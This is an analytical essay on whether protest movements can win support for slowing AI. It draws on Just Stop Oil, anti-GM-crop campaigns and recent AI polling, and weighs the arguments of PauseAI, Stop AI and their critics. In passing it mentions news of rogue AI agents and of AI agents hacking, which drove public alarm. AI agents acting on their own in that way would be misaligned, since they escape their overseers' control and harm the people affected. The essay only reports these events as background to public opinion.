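Just Stop Oil became well known, but few people could say what it wanted. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group but only about 7% could describe its demand reasonably accurately. As the protests became more famous, reporters wrote more about the disruption and less about the demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. AI campaigners risk the same problem, and their demand is more complicated to explain.

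Opinion on licences even moved against Just Stop Oil's position for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by the end of July 42% thought the government was right to issue new licences and 27% thought it was wrong. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security, since it came mainly from Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. Still, opponents used the group to attack Labour, which the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again.

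Just Stop Oil's own members suffered serious consequences. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group in 2023, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. Conservative ministers cited the group to justify new laws against protest, which the police then used mainly against it. In the 2023 survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a poll a year later a majority approved of the sentences for Just Stop Oil. The group was not the only cause of the tougher laws, since 63% of people wanted to criminalise tactics such as roadblocks before it became known.

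Stop AI is therefore wrong to treat the case as proof that blocking company entrances works. Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots early on, but became famous for disrupting traffic, sport and museums. It also asked for something that a British government could decide by itself and a party close to power was willing to adopt. AI campaigners could learn from that part of the case. Berglund and colleagues cite research finding that protest by American environmental and peace movements rarely changed policy unless they already had favourable public opinion and political allies.

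### Whether AI groups can look separate

A radical flank can help moderates only if the public can tell the two apart. Özden thinks people can do this in the climate movement because groups such as Friends of the Earth are so well known, and Social Change Lab says the effect may work best in large movements. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convince people that the factions are one group.

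Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety groups would fail the test. He says so few people know the field that a visible protest would define it for everyone else, and opponents would use any misstep against the experts. Shared funders would make it easy to link the experts to the protesters. American officials, he says, already watch where AI safety money comes from and dismiss advice they can trace to the major donors. A newspaper reader could also easily confuse PauseAI with Stop AI, and both with the research organisations that talk about AI safety.

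The experiments compared blockades, vandalism and threats with peaceful marches, which served as the moderate alternative. The disruptive tactics lowered support and made moderates look better by contrast. Leicht's warning covers PauseAI as well as Stop AI, but these experiments give little reason to think that a lawful march would hurt a think tank's reputation, even if the marchers' demands were far more radical than its own.

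Moderates can also distinguish themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they did so openly. PauseAI can point to its split with Stop AI's founders over civil disobedience. Think tanks can publish their funding and turn down donors who also pay for blockades. Leicht himself urges funders to dissociate themselves from movement-building, so he seems to accept that separation is possible.

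Moderate groups can protect themselves from blame by distancing themselves from disruptive ones, but an AI group would also need to be known to the public to gain support as Friends of the Earth did. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth's goals when Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries. An AI policy institute that hardly anyone can name has much less to gain from being compared with a disruptive group, and it may first appear in the news when it comments on another group's blockade.

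## Whether AI risk is too technical and too little noticed

Some sceptics accept that protest helped earlier movements but doubt that AI is the same kind of issue. They object that AI risk is too technical for a mass movement to handle, and that too few people think about it for a small protest to do much good. Either objection could be true without the other. For example, people might worry about AI constantly and still ask for useless laws.

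### Demands that go out of date

Leicht makes the technical objection most fully. He argues that a movement holds together because its members commit to specific demands, so changing those demands feels like betrayal and leads to splits. But useful AI policies change with the technology. They depend, for instance, on how good Chinese models are and on whether companies improve a model by training it more or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. An earlier movement might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Leicht thinks either demand would be unworkable by now.

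Stop AI, the group that blocks company entrances, has this problem because it still wants governments to destroy every model at or above GPT-4's level. PauseAI, which keeps to lawful protest, has less of this problem because the international agency it wants could revise the technical limits without protesters having to change their demands. Climate change is technical too, and people marched about it without agreeing on the right carbon price.

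Leicht answers that a vague demand for AI regulation lets politicians pass a law that does little about the worst dangers. He also expects more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement. That risk looks real, given how mixed the London crowd was in February 2026.

He contrasts AI safety with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He says AI safety has no goal that ambitious, and that small measures such as whistleblower protection do not draw large crowds. But a worldwide pause is at least as ambitious as Brexit, so his objection is stronger against a mass movement for the detailed measures that think tanks prefer than against one for a pause, whether or not a pause is good policy.

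### Progress that nobody can see

Leicht also points out that road-safety campaigners can count deaths. If seat belts stop bringing the number down, they can turn to speed limits and everyone will understand why. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way, and some apparent victories may be harmful. For example, a company that keeps its most advanced models for internal use looks cautious, but Leicht thinks this could make matters worse.

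The climate comparison helps campaigners less here. Results are slow, but scientists publish temperatures and emissions every year, so the movement can tell whether it is winning. Other critics of PauseAI add that climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them, while AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Civil-rights protesters had even clearer advantages, because their movement had identifiable victims, cameras could record the injustice, and anyone could see when a lunch counter began serving Black customers. Climate protest therefore supports the campaigners' view that the public can rally around a complicated subject, but the civil-rights movement supports the sceptics on how much visible harm matters.

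AI accidents could make the danger more visible, but their number is a poor measure of progress. Fewer accidents in a year would not show that the risk of extinction had fallen, because a more capable system might cause no minor accidents before a major one.

### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

European protests against genetically modified crops are a useful test of the objection that AI risk is too technical. In the mid-1980s most Europeans hardly knew what genetic modification was, and the crops never caused a disaster that campaigners could point to. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

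Policy followed quickly. In 1997 several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets began removing modified ingredients in March 1998, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new crops. The result was a de facto moratorium, in which no new crops were approved even though no law forbade them.

The protests were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, an American seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. These stunts got a lot of press coverage. The campaign does not seem to have needed crowds of tens of thousands.

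The campaign against genetically modified crops was lucky in its timing. Mad cow disease became a food scandal in March 1996, just as the first modified crops arrived, and scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep the following February. Both events made people uneasy about what scientists and food companies were doing, though neither had anything to do with the safety of modified crops. It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion came from the protests and how much from the news.

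The campaigners also had advantages that AI groups lack. Green parties sat in several governments. A country could ban a crop without waiting for a treaty, and a supermarket could drop modified ingredients at little cost because shoppers had seen little benefit from them. Many people find AI useful, and governments treat it as a contest with rival powers, which they never did with modified crops. Some activists also destroyed crops, which made field trials expensive to guard. Lawful marches would not add that expense, which was one reason the number of trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

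One success shows that a protest movement can win on a technical subject. It is weak evidence of how often such movements succeed, particularly since people looking for lessons tend to pick a campaign that won.

### What people say about AI with and without a prompt

In its *Most Important Problem* polling series, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In autumn 2026, about 1% named technology, and Gallup had no separate category for AI. AI therefore seems to have very low salience, but the figures were also low for climate or the environment (1%, after decades of campaigning) and race relations (3%).

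Asking people to name the top priority may be too strict a test of whether they care about an issue. In 2023 fewer than 1 in 200 Americans named Medicare or Social Security, yet voters clearly care about their pensions. The climate figure could also mean that protest rarely keeps an issue on people's minds for long, as Gethin and Pons found in their study of 14 waves of American protest.

People sound far more worried when a pollster raises the subject. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported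 independent safety standards, even if they delayed development. A week later, Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll.

People usually worry more about other harms than about human extinction. Asked to choose, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. People also worry about everyday problems. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 29% named higher electricity prices as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) finds that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

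This combination of broad agreement and little attention could make publicity more valuable. An AI group could gain by getting people who already agree with it to think about the subject more often, whereas a group trying to change minds about abortion has to win over people who have already decided. Getting supporters to think about an issue more is close to what Wasow means by agenda seeding. The extra attention may not last, but Brehm and Gruhl's German results also suggest that protest has the most effect while an issue is new.

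Social Change Lab, a protest research group, surveyed academics about what makes movements succeed. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important factor in how a group organises, but thought it worked better for issues that already had broad support. Slowing AI down has that support, but the permanent ban that Stop AI wants probably does not. The survey is also limited because it collected expert opinions and did not measure what disruption achieved.

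Campaigners may not have long to use this opening, because the issue is becoming partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. PauseAI US had hoped to avoid such a split.

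### The danger of a bad first impression

The second objection concerns people who first hear of AI risk through a protest. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a post from early 2025 on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are easiest to persuade the first time they hear a case, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. If a small march is their introduction to AI risk, the post argues, they will associate the subject with "those crazy fringe protestors".

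In the writer's view, a first protest attracts people willing to stand up alone, and the next attracts people who needed to see someone else go first. Each protest makes the next one larger, but only if many people already privately agree. The writer thought that most of the public had no opinion on AI risk, and concluded that campaigners should inform people before marching. Other critics add that passers-by learn less from a placard than from a leaflet, and that many associate the look of activism with blocked roads and damaged paintings.

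The public has changed since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that 70% of Americans in 2026 described themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% two years earlier, and that their attitudes towards it had become more negative. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, and knowing about chatbots is different from understanding how humans could lose control of AI. But 73% are concerned about human survival, so most people have probably heard of the danger before they see a march. Campaigners who hand out flyers report that passers-by become friendlier when they learn that the subject is AI.

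The experiments on disruptive tactics do not answer this question, because they did not test how people respond when they first hear of a cause from a few dozen people with placards. Feinberg and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a little-known movement might begin with extreme action, which is the opposite of the LessWrong advice.

Campaigners cannot fully control the impression they make. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that after a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, AI-generated coverage illustrated the event with a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs. The article concludes that the AI safety movement may need a broader base to achieve its goals. A movement that looked more like the general public would also be harder to caricature.

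### Whether warnings of extinction bring people out

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) blame the message for the lack of a mass movement on AI risk. They note that experts' warnings of extinction had been in the news for about three years, yet hardly anyone searched the web for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. They argue that the warnings failed because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dramatic, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

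In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs and children did best overall and existential risk did worst, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

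This evidence is useful for choosing which message to prioritize, but it does not show that warnings of extinction fail. The method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, found in its own experiments that media coverage of extinction risk increased support for a pause. Its founder, commenting on the LessWrong post, says that a leading AI professor speaking through a trusted outlet seems to work best.

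The test also did not measure whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely saw this as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore bring few people to a march. Each theme's score was also based on only three sentences, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the overall mental-health score.

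The movement against nuclear weapons is a difficult case for Trippenbach and colleagues, because it mobilised people against a threat of annihilation. They reply that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That seems right, but it implies that people can respond to an extreme danger once they can picture it. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026 fits this, since the news about hacking by AI agents had given people something to picture.

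If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about jobs and children, Leicht's worry about capture becomes more serious. A law that protects children from harmful chatbots would please many of the new recruits but do nothing to slow the training of more powerful models. Climate campaigners faced a similar difficulty and dealt with it partly by connecting warming to traffic fumes, which people could smell. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the AI safety movement could learn from them, since both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

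### What the AI protests themselves reveal

Research on AI protest is mostly descriptive so far. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement, concentrated in rich countries and divided between those who campaign on present harms and those who campaign on extinction. Writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab contrasts scattered, local AI protests with the climate movement, which turned separate concerns into a global demand.

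Social Change Lab has also sought money for experiments on which messages mobilise people, in its appeal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so similar tests by researchers without ties to funders of protest would help. Polls taken just before and after an AI protest, like the polling around Just Stop Oil's motorway campaign, are hard to find, and without them nobody can tell whether the London marches changed opinion.

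Attendance is easier to measure, and campaigners have argued about it for some time. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a PauseAI organiser wrote that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, but acknowledged that turnout in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people. Another commenter replied that protests against an American internet-piracy bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart had started large, and guessed that a movement that hasn't grown for many months probably never will. A third pointed out that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on a long local tradition of environmental protest.

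San Francisco has since had a bigger march. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant's account, suggests that roughly 150 people took part. The London marches have grown even more. This growth counts against the prediction that small protests would stay small, and some of the newcomers were not AI enthusiasts. At the February march in London, people interviewed by a Transformer reporter had not been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. So people will march about AI without mastering the details. But turnout doesn't measure how many people a movement persuades, and alarming news about AI may explain much of the growth.

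Violence threatens the movement's reputation more than a strange-looking placard does. OpenAI staff were allegedly threatened in November 2025, and in April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but opponents can still use such events against them. Wasow's work on the 1960s suggests that violence can push voters away from a cause, although he studied riots in many cities rather than isolated acts.

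Two Quinnipiac University polls offer a rough check on how the public reacted. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between 30 March 2026, before the attack, and September, when it was 53%. Either the attack produced no large, lasting rise in sympathy for AI, or the summer's news about rogue agents offset it. The question was about AI, however, and people could easily have thought less of the activists while still fearing the technology.
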